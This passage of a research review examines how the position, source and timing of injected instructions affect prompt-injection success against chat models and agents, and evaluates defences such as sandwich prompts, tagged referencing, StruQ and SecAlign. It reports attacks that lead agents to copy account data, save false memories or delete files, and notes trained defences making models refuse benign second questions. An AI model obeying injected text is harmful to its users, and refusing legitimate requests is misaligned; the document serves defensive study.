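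In another test, injections written in the style of a model's own reasoning succeeded 61% of the time. When the researchers had another model rephrase them to keep the argument but remove the resemblance, the rate fell to 10%. This is good evidence that style affects the outcome, but weaker evidence that the role signal is the reason, because the rephrasing changed the words as well as the signal.

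The researchers found that position had a similar effect on system text. They removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly marked system prompt 100 tokens from the start. In gpt-oss-20b, unmarked text at the very beginning scored close to 100% as system text, while the real system prompt scored about 5%. The probes can't have learned to link position with role, because each role appeared at the same positions in their training examples. The model must have learned the link, much like the positional shortcut that Wang and colleagues found in their fine-tuned models.

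Moving the system prompt changed the internal signal, which is experimental evidence that position affects it. The link between the signal and behaviour is again a correlation. In 160 conflicts between a system instruction and a user instruction, the balance between the two role scores predicted which one the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length alone.

Laddha and colleagues found that an operator's policy did better at the end on both gpt-oss models, which doesn't fit a simple version of this account. If later text registered less as system text and so carried less authority, moving the policy to the end should have weakened it. The experiments differed in that the policy was in the developer role, while Ye and colleagues moved the model's default system prompt. But any loss of authority from the late position must have been small compared with whatever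 helped the policy there. Role confusion also doesn't readily explain the boundary effect, because both competing lines were in the user role whether or not they shared a message.

### Adding attention to the system prompt

If instructions lose force because they get too little attention, giving them more should help. Xiang tested this by adding a bonus to the attention scores of the system prompt's tokens while the model wrote its reply. The bonus was

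s × log((q + 1)/P)

where P is the length of the prompt in tokens, q is the position of the token being processed, counting from zero, and s sets the strength. If attention were uniform, a prompt of 20 tokens would get 1% of it at the 2,000th token. With s = 0.5, the bonus multiplies the raw weight of each prompt token by the square root of 100, which is 10, and the prompt's share rises to about 9%.

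The system prompt told the model to answer only in French, and the model wrote 2,048 tokens. An attention bonus that grew with distance, at strength s = 0.5, raised the share of replies entirely in French from 31% to 94% in Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, various strengths raised the share from 84% to between 94% and 100%. A constant bonus of the same average size worked as well in the larger model, so the extra attention evidently mattered more than the way it grew with distance.

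The gain in conversation was less certain. Xiang had the larger model tell a story in eight turns while the user wrote in English. Without a bonus, 78% of conversations stayed in French throughout. With the growing bonus, 84% or 91% did, depending on its strength, and with a constant bonus, 84% or 88% did. Each condition had only 32 conversations, so these differences could be due to chance.

The extra attention also had a drawback. Among the larger model's long single replies, the share that discussed the instruction itself in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Some of this discussion was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after the story had ended.

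Boosting any text might change a model's behaviour, so Xiang ran a control on Pythia-160m, comparing a bonus on the prompt with an equally strong bonus on a passage of the same length just after it. Without a bonus, the prompt's effect in the eleventh layer faded as a power law with an exponent of 0.65, where a lower exponent means slower fading. At s = 1, the bonus on the prompt lowered the exponent to 0.25, while the control lowered it only to 0.53. This supports the idea that attention to the prompt itself matters, but the experiment measured the network's internal state, not whether the model followed the prompt.

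The French test is the most direct evidence here that changing attention can change whether a model follows an instruction. But it doesn't show that attention explains the positional preferences, because the system prompt stayed in one place and the user never asked for a reply in another language. To test that explanation, a researcher could put two conflicting lines in separate messages, increase the model's attention to the first, and see whether the model then follows it as often as it does when both lines are in the same message.

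## Whether an injection's position decides if it succeeds

Someone who plants an instruction in a web page can put it at the top, in the middle or at the end. Several research teams have tested whether position affects how often models follow an injected instruction by moving it without changing its wording.

These tests differ from Laddha and colleagues' experiments on harmless conflicts, which swapped the order of two lines. When the user's request comes before the document, moving the injected instruction within the document changes its distance from the reply, but it is always nearer to the reply than the user's request. Nearest-neighbour bias, as Li, Wang and colleagues measured it in 2025, therefore predicts the same result in every position. Only a stronger claim, that a model is more likely to follow an instruction the closer it is to the reply, predicts that injections will work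 best at the end.

### A second question in the search results

Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of that claim in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*. They gave eight chat models a user's question, followed by a passage standing in for a web search result. The passage contained a second, injected question and the answers to both. In a system message, they instructed the models to ignore any instructions in the passage, so the models should have answered only the user's question. The injected question was harmless, so the models had no safety reason to refuse it.

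The researchers used two measures. Let A be a model's accuracy on the user's questions when the passage is clean, A* its accuracy on the same questions when the passage contains an injected question, and B* its accuracy on the injected questions. The performance drop rate (PDR) is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

PDR = (A − A*) / A

The instruction discrimination rate (IDR) is the user's share of the correct answers:

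IDR = A* / (A* + B*)

Suppose a model answers 80% of the users' questions correctly when the passages are clean. When the passages contain injected questions, it correctly answers 60% of the users' questions and 20% of the injected ones. Its PDR is 0.25 and its IDR is 0.75. A robust model has a PDR near 0 and an IDR near 1.

Both measures count only correct answers, so a model that tries to answer the injected question but gets it wrong has a better IDR than it should. The IDR also doesn't show how often the model answers either question correctly, since rates of 6% and 2% give 0.75 as well. Three people read the replies to 100 test cases and found that Claude 2 and Zephyr 7B tended to answer both questions, which neither measure shows.

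The researchers put the injected question at the start, middle or end of the passage. The five less robust models did worse with the question in the middle than at the start, and worst with it at the end. The three most robust models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and Vicuna 33B, were less sensitive to position, but their performance also fell significantly when the question came at the end.

Li, Peng and colleagues suggest that the weaker models concentrate on the last part of a prompt and continue it. The results fit that explanation, but the end of the passage was also the end of the whole prompt, so the experiment can't show whether closeness to the reply matters or whether coming last in the passage has some other advantage. All eight models are also now several generations old.

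### The start, middle and end of a source

In October 2026, Guo, Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on agents in *Where You Inject Matters*. They built 30 long tasks in three areas: coding, general tool use (such as email, banking and travel) and office workflows that involve several services. In each run, one source contained an injected instruction at its start, middle or end. A program checked whether the agent had carried it out.

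They counted only the runs in which the agent had read the injected text. This matters because agents often skip files. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, opened a project's documentation in fewer than 5% of its coding runs, so a raw success rate would have made the documentation look like a very safe place for an injection. The rates by position were:

| Area | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
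| Tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Workflows | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |

Injections placed at the end succeeded most often in all three areas. Their success rate was 11.7 percentage points higher than that of injections at the start in tool use, but only 0.4 points higher in coding. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, and a gap of 0.4 points could easily be chance. In workflows, the rate more than doubled from start to end, though from a very low base.

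Guo, Liu and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with a recency effect, since text at the end is closer to the agent's next action. But the success rate doesn't rise steadily with closeness. In tool use, injections in the middle succeeded almost exactly as often as those at the start, and in coding they succeeded slightly less often. The very end seems to help, possibly for a reason other than distance. When an instruction is in the middle of a file, the text after it may draw the model back to its task.

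*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested injections in papers submitted for peer review. It also found that, with Gemini 3 Flash, an injection at the bottom of a paper did much better than one at the top, a quarter of the way down or in the middle. The injection's wording mattered even more than its position.

A better position can't help much when an injection already works nearly every time. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens and found that injections remained effective at the beginning, middle and end. With no defence, its default model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave papers the high rating specified in the injection in 100% of synthetic reviews.

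### Which source contains the text

In Guo, Liu and colleagues' tests, whether an injection succeeded depended more on which file or service it was in than on its position there. The coding tests used seven injected requests, ranging from listing the project's files to deleting a system file. Averaged over the seven, GPT-5.4 followed the injection 26% of the time in a README (a project's introductory documentation), 18% in a to-do file, 10% in data files and 6% in code files. The gap between READMEs and code files was 20 percentage points, compared with 2 points between the best and worst positions within a file.

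In tool use, GPT-4o's average ranged from 28% for emails to about 60% for web pages and reviews. In workflows, GPT-5.4's ranged from 0% for the task tracker Jira to 7% for the messaging service Slack. The researchers call this pattern the trust region effect, because agents behave as though they trust some parts of their surroundings more than others.

In their most telling comparison, the researchers put the injected instruction at the end of the user's request or in a tool's description. GPT-5.4 then followed it every time for four of the seven coding requests. One of these asked the agent to copy a file of account data to another location. GPT-5.4 did so in 100% of cases when the instruction was in either of those places, but in only 17% when it was in the README. The model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions before it opens any file, so they are further from its next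 action than the README is. If distance were the main influence, injections there should have been the least effective. An attacker who controls only a document can't normally write in either place.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found a gap in the same direction in a study of compliance documents. Injections succeeded 73.2% of the time when the researchers appended them to the prompt and 57.0% when they put them inside the source document. Moving the text also changed its apparent source, so the comparison can't show whether position or source mattered.

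However, "trust" describes the agents' behaviour without explaining it. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred trust from success rates and did not measure anything inside the models. An agent might follow a README more often because developers really do put instructions for contributors there, or because the README seemed relevant to the task. The experiment encouraged agents to see the README as relevant, because every coding task began by telling them to get familiar with the project, including any documentation they came across. An agent could reasonably have treated the README as part of what the user had asked it to consider.

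Other studies suggest that relevance matters. Li, Peng and colleagues found that most of the models they tested lost less accuracy when the injected text was an unrelated request, such as one for a haiku, than when it was a question about the passage. For the two 7-billion-parameter models, both kinds of injection had similar effects. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested injections in different sections of profile pages. Injections generally succeeded less often when the user directed the agent to a particular section. The exception was the "About" section, where success rose from 52% to 59%. Nearly all the successful injections against Llama 4 Maverick were in that section. An instruction may fit more naturally into its free-flowing text than into a list of facts, though the result could also depend on how that one site lays out its pages.

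### When an agent meets the injection

An agent reads its sources one after another, so an injection also has a position in time. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in tasks averaging about 16 steps, injections succeeded most often at the earliest point where the agent could read them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if more recent injections had an advantage. Within a single tool result, though, injections in later fields succeeded more often, which is consistent with the advantage of placing an injection at the end of a source.

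These two findings can be reconciled. Each tool result is the latest message when it arrives, so an injection at step 2 is as near to the agent's next action as one at step 12, and it has more steps left to take effect. The agent is also more likely to reach the earlier injection. Mou and colleagues chose places that the agent had read during a clean run of the task, but an agent can take a different route on the next run.

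Guo, Liu and colleagues tested reading order more directly by writing a version of one four-source workflow task for each of the 24 possible orders, which gave 1,440 runs. When GPT-5.4 read the injection, it followed the instruction in 6.8% of runs if the source containing it came first, 3.5% if it came second, 5.4% if third and 4.9% if fourth. The margins of error overlap, so the order made no clear difference.

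The researchers conclude that the identity of the source matters more than the reading order, but this test supports that only weakly. The rates for the four sources ranged from 1.4% to 6.9%, which isn't much wider than the range for reading order, and most of their margins of error overlap. Injections succeeded so rarely that even 1,440 runs leave a lot of uncertainty.

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, reported a much steeper fall. Across 20 short tasks, GPT-4o-mini followed 60% of injections in the first tool result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third and none in the fourth or fifth. Rashidi concludes that depth is the dominant influence on success. But Rashidi also estimated how often the agent had stopped before it reached the injection:

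| Tool result with the injection | Followed | Reached but not followed | Never reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 |

Most of the later injections failed because the agent finished before reaching them. Each task involved only three tools, so an agent had no need to make a fourth or fifth call. Among the runs that reached the injection, the agent followed it in 12 of 18 cases at the first result, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. The success rate may still decline with position, but with so few runs the difference could be chance. In one of the two successes at the third position, the agent had called the third tool first.

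Rashidi notes that cleaning only the first tool result would have covered 67% of the successful injections in these tasks, but the figure mainly reflects how short the tasks were. An agent that has to read ten files would be exposed to all ten. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed no injections at any depth. With the injection in the first result, it answered without calling a tool in 9 of the 20 tasks and ignored the injection in the other 11.

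Much of the disagreement about early and late steps probably comes from whether studies separate reaching an injection from following it. The two studies that found an advantage for early steps didn't limit their success rates to runs in which the agent had read the injection. The study that did apply this limit found that the step had little effect.

### A defence that watches the edges

Injections usually succeed more often at the end, but one experiment found the opposite. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that save facts about a user for later conversations. The researchers tried hiding an instruction to save a false fact in five positions: before a document, at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, and after it.

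They ran this test with a defence switched on. The defence put a marker at each end of the document, followed by a reminder that the document was untrusted and that the model should not save memories on its word alone. The user's question came after the reminder. The table shows how often each model saved the false fact:

| Model and type of false fact | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
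| Kimi K2.6, preferences and beliefs | 6% | 61% | 58% | 53% | 3% |
| Kimi K2.6, how to carry out tasks | 0% | 16% | 12% | 14% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5, preferences and beliefs | 3% | 8% | 8% | 7% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5, how to carry out tasks | 2% | 6% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

For Kimi K2.6, an injection inside the document succeeded far more often than one at either end. Injections after the document had one of the lowest success rates, though they would be expected to have the highest if closeness to the reply determined success.

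The defence is the most likely reason injections at the edges did badly. Without it, an injection after the document led Kimi to save false preferences and beliefs 95% of the time, so that position isn't weak in itself. The defence's markers and reminder are right next to text at the edges and may make the model more suspicious of it. The reminder can't be the whole explanation, because an injection before the document also did badly, even though the reminder was a whole document away.

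Another possibility is that the injected text, which the researchers had tuned against this defence, suited some positions better than others. Running the same five positions without the defence would help settle the question, but the paper doesn't include that comparison for either model.

The paper does include a smaller test on six open models, apparently without the defence. The researchers put the injection either after the document or at a random sentence within it, in 125 documents for each model. The injection succeeded in 35% of trials at the end (263 of 750) and 32% at a random place (238 of 750). Four models were more vulnerable at the end, one was more vulnerable at a random place, and gpt-oss-20b never complied. This difference is much closer to the small advantage that other studies found for placing the injection at the end.

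The defence's effect also depended on the model. With the defence, GPT-5.5 saved at most 8% of the false facts wherever the injection was, although it had saved nearly all of the false preferences and beliefs without it. For GPT-5.5, the markers and reminder evidently protected the middle of the document almost as well as its edges.

### How much of the success position explains

The rates published by Guo, Liu and colleagues allow a rough comparison of position with other influences. Let p be the average success rate, and let V be the variance of the rates across the groups being compared, such as the three positions. Single trials either succeed or fail, so their total variance is p(1 − p), and the share that the grouping explains is

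share = V / (p(1 − p))

For tool use, the rates by position were 0.395, 0.401 and 0.512. Their mean is 0.436 and their variance is about 0.0029. Since 0.436 × 0.564 is about 0.246, position explains roughly 1.2% of the variation. The same calculation for the other groupings gives:

| Area and model | Position within the source | Kind of source | What the injection asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, GPT-4o | 1.2% | 6% | Not reported separately |
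| Coding, GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 4% | 32% |
| Workflows, GPT-5.4 | 0.6% | 2% | 6% |

These figures are calculated as if each group had the same number of trials, and chance differences between groups inflate them a little, so only the large contrasts are informative. In coding, success depended most on what the injection requested. GPT-5.4 often complied with requests to list files or write insecure database code, but it never deleted the system file when the request came from a file in the project.

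Position still made a practical difference in tool use, where moving an injection from the start to the end of a source made GPT-4o about 30% more likely to follow it. An attacker would put the injection at the end, since doing so takes no extra effort.

The choice of model made a bigger difference than position. With the same injected text, success in coding ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 to 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 followed the text in 0.6% of coding cases and never in the other two areas. When success rates are at or near zero, position can make almost no difference, although a model that resists one fixed text might not resist others.

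An injection's wording and presentation can matter as much as its position. Pulipaka and colleagues phrased the same request in five ways and tested each on Kimi without a defence. The injections' average success rates ranged from 3% to 96%. They also tested GPT-5.5 in setups modelled on three companies' assistants, which differed in their system prompts, memory tools and presentation of documents. The injection succeeded 97% of the time in one setup and 3% and 1% in the others. In tests by Mou and colleagues, injections succeeded much more often in free text than in structured formats such as JSON, perhaps because these make it clearer where each piece of data begins and ends.

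The results also show that nearest-neighbour bias can't fully explain prompt injection, because being the nearest instruction is not enough for an injection to succeed. The small chat models in the 2025 separator experiment nearly always did only the last task. If agents behaved that way, they would follow almost any injection in a tool result as soon as they read it, because it would be the nearest instruction. GPT-5.4 did so in 12.2% of coding cases, 3.8% of workflow cases and 0.3% of tool-use cases. The comparison isn't exact, since the tasks in the separator experiment were harmless and both appeared to come from the user.

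In most of these tests, position changed the odds modestly but did not decide the outcome. The main exception is the defended version of Kimi. In their main evaluation, Pulipaka and colleagues put the injection after the document and found that the defence held the rate of false preferences and beliefs to 3.2% with text tuned against it. When they moved the injection inside the document, the rate rose to between 53% and 61%. Testing only the usual position would have made the defence look far stronger than it was.

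## Placing or repeating trusted instructions after untrusted text

If a model favours the latest instruction, an application can put the trusted instruction after the web page or email that the model has to process. Or it can keep the instruction at the start of the prompt and repeat it at the end. Developers call this repetition the sandwich defence, because the two copies enclose the data.

In Laddha and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 models followed an operator's policy more often when it was sent last, but the competing lines were harmless. Most tests with prompt injections have repeated the instruction instead of moving it.

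### The layouts before and after

In the beekeeping example, suppose that the injected request for a poem comes at the end of the page. The last three columns show which instruction each reading of "nearest" favours:

| Layout | Order | Nearest the reply | Nearest the data | In the latest message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message, no defence | Request, page, injection | Injected | Tie | No prediction |
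| One message, request moved | Page, injection, request | Trusted | Injected | No prediction |
| One message, request repeated | Request, page, injection, request | Trusted | Tie | No prediction |
| Agent, no defence | User's request; tool call; tool result with page and injection | Injected | Injected | Injected |
| Agent, request repeated | The same, then a new user message with the request | Trusted | Injected | Trusted |

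When the trusted instructions and the untrusted text are in one message, only the reply reading predicts that repeating the instructions after the text (the sandwich) will help. In an agent, the reply and message readings both predict that it will help, while the data reading predicts no change.

If a sandwich prompt, which repeats the instruction after the data, works, that doesn't prove either reading right, because the second copy also gives the instruction more emphasis. A researcher can separate the effects of position and emphasis by putting both copies before the data and checking whether the second copy helps as much.

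### Repeating the request within a message

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness via Referencing*, ran something close to that comparison. They gave nine models 900 questions, each with a passage that contained an injected instruction, and presented the injections in five ways. One defence repeated the question after the passage. Another repeated it before the passage, with a warning that someone might try to change the instruction. The table averages the attack success rates over the five kinds of attack:

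| Model | No defence | Repeated before, with a warning | Repeated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 59% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 68% | 33% |
| Qwen2 7B | 84% | 82% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76% | 60% | 29% |
| Qwen2 72B | 63% | 58% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52% | 32% | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 25% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 19% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 18% | 10% |

The later copy worked better in all nine models, by 7 to 48 percentage points. The two defences also differ in wording, but the warning should, if anything, help the earlier copy. The result is good evidence that the position of the repeated instruction matters, and it fits the reply reading.

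A sandwich prompt puts the trusted instruction both before and after the untrusted text, so its effectiveness need not conflict with Laddha and colleagues' finding that models usually follow the first of two lines inside one message. The measures also differ, because an attack here counts as successful even if the reply also answers the user's question.

The sandwich defence still let through between 8% and 40% of the attacks. This may be partly because the repeated question came before the marker that closed the data section. A model that had learned to give less weight to text between those markers might have given less weight to the repeated question too.

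### Repeating the request in an agent

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, ran an early test on agents, pairing 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. When the software repeated the user's request after every tool call, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 27.8% of the time. The paper gives the rate without a defence as 47.7% in some places and 57.7% in another, so the reduction was about 20 or 30 points.

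Repeating the request also raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack, from 69.0% to 85.5%. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the repetition put more emphasis on the original instructions. If so, some of the gain under attack may have come from keeping the agent on its task rather than from the order of the two instructions.

In a later run of the same benchmark, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that repeating the request raised GPT-4o's task completion under attack from 60.9% to 69.9%. About three-quarters of the gain came from office tasks, where completion rose from 50.2% to 76.5%. Completion barely changed in the Slack tasks. The paper notes that some injections in the benchmark overwrite information the agent needs, such as the contents of a bill, so no defence could complete every task.

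Results on newer models are less encouraging. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, used the sandwich as a baseline for a defence that retrains the model. Their software added a user message with the original task after every tool result. They measured attack success on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of longer tasks in which outside text can also contain legitimate instructions. They also measured task success without attacks on BFCL, which tests tool use over several turns of conversation, and on WorkBench, which sets workplace tasks. Each cell shows the rate without and then with the sandwich:

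| Model | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDyn | Task success, BFCL | Task success, WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 39.5% → 34.1% | 53.4% → 56.1% | 57.0% → 33.0% | 55.9% → 54.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 11.7% → 6.3% | 17.6% → 11.9% | 30.0% → 19.0% | 21.3% → 12.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 5.8% → 3.8% | 4.2% → 1.8% | 50.0% → 46.0% | 83.0% → 84.5% |

On AgentDojo, attack success fell by only 2 to 5 points. Gemma, the most vulnerable of the three models, benefited little on one benchmark and not at all on the other. Dhouib and colleagues tested the sandwich defence only once per model, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

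One plausible cause of the large losses on BFCL is that the software kept repeating the original task. Once the user had moved on to a second request, the latest message would still contain the first, and a model that favours the latest message would go back to it. Repeating the user's most recent request instead might avoid the problem. An outdated request can't explain Nemotron's loss on WorkBench, though, because the agent there has only one task.

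### Late text, longer prompts and leaks

If the software adds a reminder only once, the agent's next tool result comes after it. Both agent studies therefore repeated the request after every tool result, which makes the prompt longer.

If the request has r tokens and the agent reads n tool results, the final prompt contains nr extra tokens. The model also has to process the growing prompt again at each step, so the total is larger:

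r(1 + 2 + … + n) = rn(n + 1)/2

Repeating a 200-token request after each of 50 tool results makes the final prompt 10,000 tokens longer, and the model processes 255,000 extra tokens over the task. Software that stores and reuses earlier calculations can avoid much of this extra processing, but the repeated text still takes up space in the prompt.

Putting the user's instruction last also doesn't guarantee that it overrides the untrusted text. The user's question came last in Pulipaka and colleagues' defended assistant, but Kimi K2.6 saved more than half of the false preferences and beliefs hidden in the document.

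Repeating an instruction can also expose it. Li and colleagues tested a sandwich reminder on Mistral 7B, a small open model, against an attack that combined several techniques. The reminder lowered the attack success rate in most cases, but when the attacker tried to make the model reveal its system prompt, the success rate rose from 12.4% to 25.3%. The researchers attribute the rise to the repetition, which is plausible because it puts a second copy of the confidential text close to the reply. This matters mainly for operators, since a user's own request isn't secret from the user. An operator could reduce the risk by repeating only the instructions that describe the current task.

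Most of these tests used attacks that were not designed to overcome the reminder, and Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that repeating the request would stop attackers who adapted to it. Prompt-level defences are not reliable against such attackers. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the defences it tested with adaptive attacks, including kinds stronger than prompt-level ones, offered both strong security and strong usefulness.

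### Reminders when nobody is attacking

Reminders may be more useful against ordinary forgetting, where no one is trying to defeat them. Mittal, who found that extra work made models break formatting rules, also tested a prompt designed to prevent this. It put the rule under a heading marking it as important, then gave the task, and ended by telling the model to follow all the formatting instructions above. Unlike a sandwich prompt, it referred back to the rule at the end without repeating it.

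Compliance was 67% to 88% with the ordinary prompts and 90% to 100% with the new ones. When the models had five arithmetic problems to solve, compliance rose from 66.7% to 92.6% in o4-mini, from 72.2% to 100% in DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 70.4% to 98.1% in Llama 3.3 70B. Averaged over all the added tasks, compliance rose by 12.7 to 17.7 percentage points.

In one passage, Mittal credits the recovery to the final sentence, the reminder, but the new prompt also added the heading and left out the writing request that originally came with the rule. Instead of writing an essay without commas and then solving a problem, the model only had to solve the problem without commas. This reduced the work and removed any doubt about which task the rule covered. Such doubt explained many of the failures with the ordinary prompts. The change could also be why compliance was often higher than when the model had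 only the original request. A fairer test would add only the final sentence to the ordinary prompt.

The new prompts may also have made the models less accurate. On multiple-choice questions, their accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower than when they answered without any formatting rule. The comparison can't separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of having a rule to follow.

### Naming the instruction behind each answer

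The sandwich tries to stop the model from following the injected instruction. Chen and colleagues proposed letting the model follow it and then deleting the result. They had noticed that models sometimes correctly name the instruction they are carrying out, even when an attack has succeeded.

Defence by referencing first puts the trusted instruction on a line of its own. The software then splits the data into further lines of at most 32 words and gives every line a tag. A system prompt with two worked examples instructs the model to find all the instructions in the text and, for each one, give the tag of its line, repeat the instruction and then answer it. The software keeps only the answer with the trusted instruction's tag and removes the tag before the user sees the reply.

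On the beekeeping page, the model might write a summary tagged as line 1, then follow the injection and write a poem tagged as line 9. The software deletes the poem, so the user sees only the summary.

The method depends less on order because the filter selects answers by tag, regardless of which instruction came last or which answer the model wrote first. Order could still cause a different failure if the model answered only the nearest task. It would write the poem and no summary, and the filter would remove the poem and leave the user with nothing. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only on prompts without attacks, so their results don't show how often this happens. They also always put the trusted instruction first, so the claim that order matters less rests on the method's design, not on an experiment that varied the order.

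The method blocked far more attacks than the sandwich. On the same 900 questions, the average attack success rate ranged from 0.2% to 2.4% across the nine models, compared with 8% to 40% for the sandwich. On a second set of questions, the highest rate for any attack on the three smallest models was 7.0%. The method mostly preserved accuracy when there was no attack. Qwen2 7B's score on the questions rose from 79.4% to 88.1%, while average accuracy at judging whether a comment is positive or negative fell by 1.5 points across the three smallest models.

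Splitting the data into tagged lines did little without the rest of the method, lowering the average attack success rate on GPT-4o mini only from 62% to 59%. The worked examples mattered more for ordinary use. Without them, some of the small models didn't keep to the required format, and the filter deleted correct answers.

An attacker who knew the trusted tag might get an injected answer past the filter, so the researchers also chose the tag at random for each prompt. Attack success stayed below 0.6% on the three models they tested. This shows that random tags don't weaken the defence, but the researchers used the same five kinds of attack, so they didn't test how well it resists an attacker who adapts to it.

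The filter can only remove whole answers. If text in the page led the model to write a misleading summary, that summary would still have the trusted tag. The experiments also covered only written replies. In an agent, a tool could send an email before the filter deleted any text, so the software would have to check which instruction each tool call serves before running it.

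## Training and architecture that separate instructions from data

Instead of repeating an instruction in the prompt, developers can change the model. They can train it to ignore commands in untrusted text, or design its architecture to encode the source of each token. They can also limit what the model can do after it has read untrusted text.

If the injected instructions in the training examples always come last, a model can learn to identify them by their position instead of their source and still get every example right.

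### Training on an instruction part and a data part

StruQ, short for "structured queries", splits a prompt into an instruction part and a data part and marks each with reserved delimiters. Li and colleagues describe training in which both parts contain instructions and the desired reply answers only the one in the instruction part. If that instruction is to summarise the beekeeping page and the page contains a request for a poem, the desired reply is only a summary.

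SecAlign trains on two replies to each prompt. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, describe the pairs in a later version of the method. The preferred reply follows the user's instruction, and the rejected one follows the injected instruction. The training algorithm, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model with a fixed copy of itself from before training. For a reply y,

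r(y) = log [P_new(y) / P_old(y)]

and the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β[r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a constant. At the start both values of r are zero, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the summary and halves that of the poem. The two values of r are then 0.69 and −0.69, and the loss falls to about 0.626. StruQ rewards the model only for making the good reply likelier, while SecAlign rewards it for widening the gap between the good reply and the bad one.

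Both methods reward the model for giving the right reply, whether it uses the delimiters or some other feature of the prompt. According to *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, the attacks in many defence datasets come in the later part of the prompt. On such data, a model that answers the instruction part and a model that answers whatever comes first give the same replies, so the loss is the same for both.

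### A bias that changes direction

Li and colleagues measured the position bias index of Mistral 7B before and after StruQ training:

| Model | PBI, no separator | PBI, separator | TBI, no separator | TBI, separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.010 | −0.942 | 0.299 | −0.004 |
| Mistral 7B after StruQ | 0.896 | 0.948 | −0.091 | −0.044 |

With a separator between the tasks, training switched the model from nearly always doing only the last task to nearly always doing only the first (a PBI of 0.948, which means that between 94.8% and 97.4% of replies did just the first task). Without a separator, the original model had almost no positional bias, and training created a strong one. The original model favoured one type of task by about 30 percentage points in either order (leads of +0.309 and −0.289). After training, the leads were +0.805 and +0.987, so position mattered far more than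 the type of task.

Both tasks in this test came from the user, so a model that had learned only to separate instructions from data should not have dropped either. Li and colleagues attribute the bias to StruQ's focus on single tasks and consider that it limits where the method can be used. StruQ was still the most effective of the three defences they tried on Mistral, although it didn't fully protect secret keys.

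A preference for the first instruction helps only when the trusted instruction comes first. If a model has StruQ's bias, putting the user's request after the web page could lead it to follow the injected instruction instead. This is a prediction from the index, which doesn't measure how the model resolves conflicts between trusted and injected instructions.

### Refusing the second question

*Surface Heuristics*, published in January 2026, tested Llama 3 and Mistral with no defence, with StruQ and with SecAlign. Each prompt contained two harmless questions from the same benchmark: MMLU, GPQA (expert-level science) or AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition). The table shows how often each model refused the first question and then how often it refused the second:

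| Model and training | MMLU | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5%, 4.0% | 0%, 8% | 0%, 6.7% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0%, 90.0% | 14%, 66% | 0%, 13.3% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5%, 34.0% | 4%, 50% | 0%, 20.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7%, 2.3% | 24%, 16% | 0%, 0% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4%, 62.2% | 14%, 34% | 0%, 40.0% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1%, 89.6% | 6%, 74% | 0%, 33.3% |

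After StruQ training, Llama 3 answered 60% of the first MMLU questions correctly but only 5% of the second ones. Without a defence, it scored 68% and 62%, so harder second questions can't explain the drop to 5%. A misunderstanding of what the user wanted can't explain it either, at least in the multiple-choice tests, because the system message asked for both answers.

The size of the effect varied a lot. On MMLU, SecAlign damaged Llama 3 much less than StruQ did, but it damaged Mistral more. The effect was smallest for Llama 3 on AIME, which has 30 problems, or 15 pairs, so StruQ's 13.3% refusal rate is two refusals, compared with one for the undefended model. The paper is inconsistent about how the undefended models were tested. One passage implies that they received the questions one at a time, but the results list separate rates for first and second questions, so they presumably received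 pairs as well.

In a further test with five questions per prompt, the StruQ-trained Mistral model was steadily less likely to respond to each successive question. If it had simply learned to answer the first question and refuse the rest, the response rate should have dropped after the first question and then levelled off. The steady decline suggests that the tendency to refuse grows with distance from the start, though the test covered only one model and one defence.

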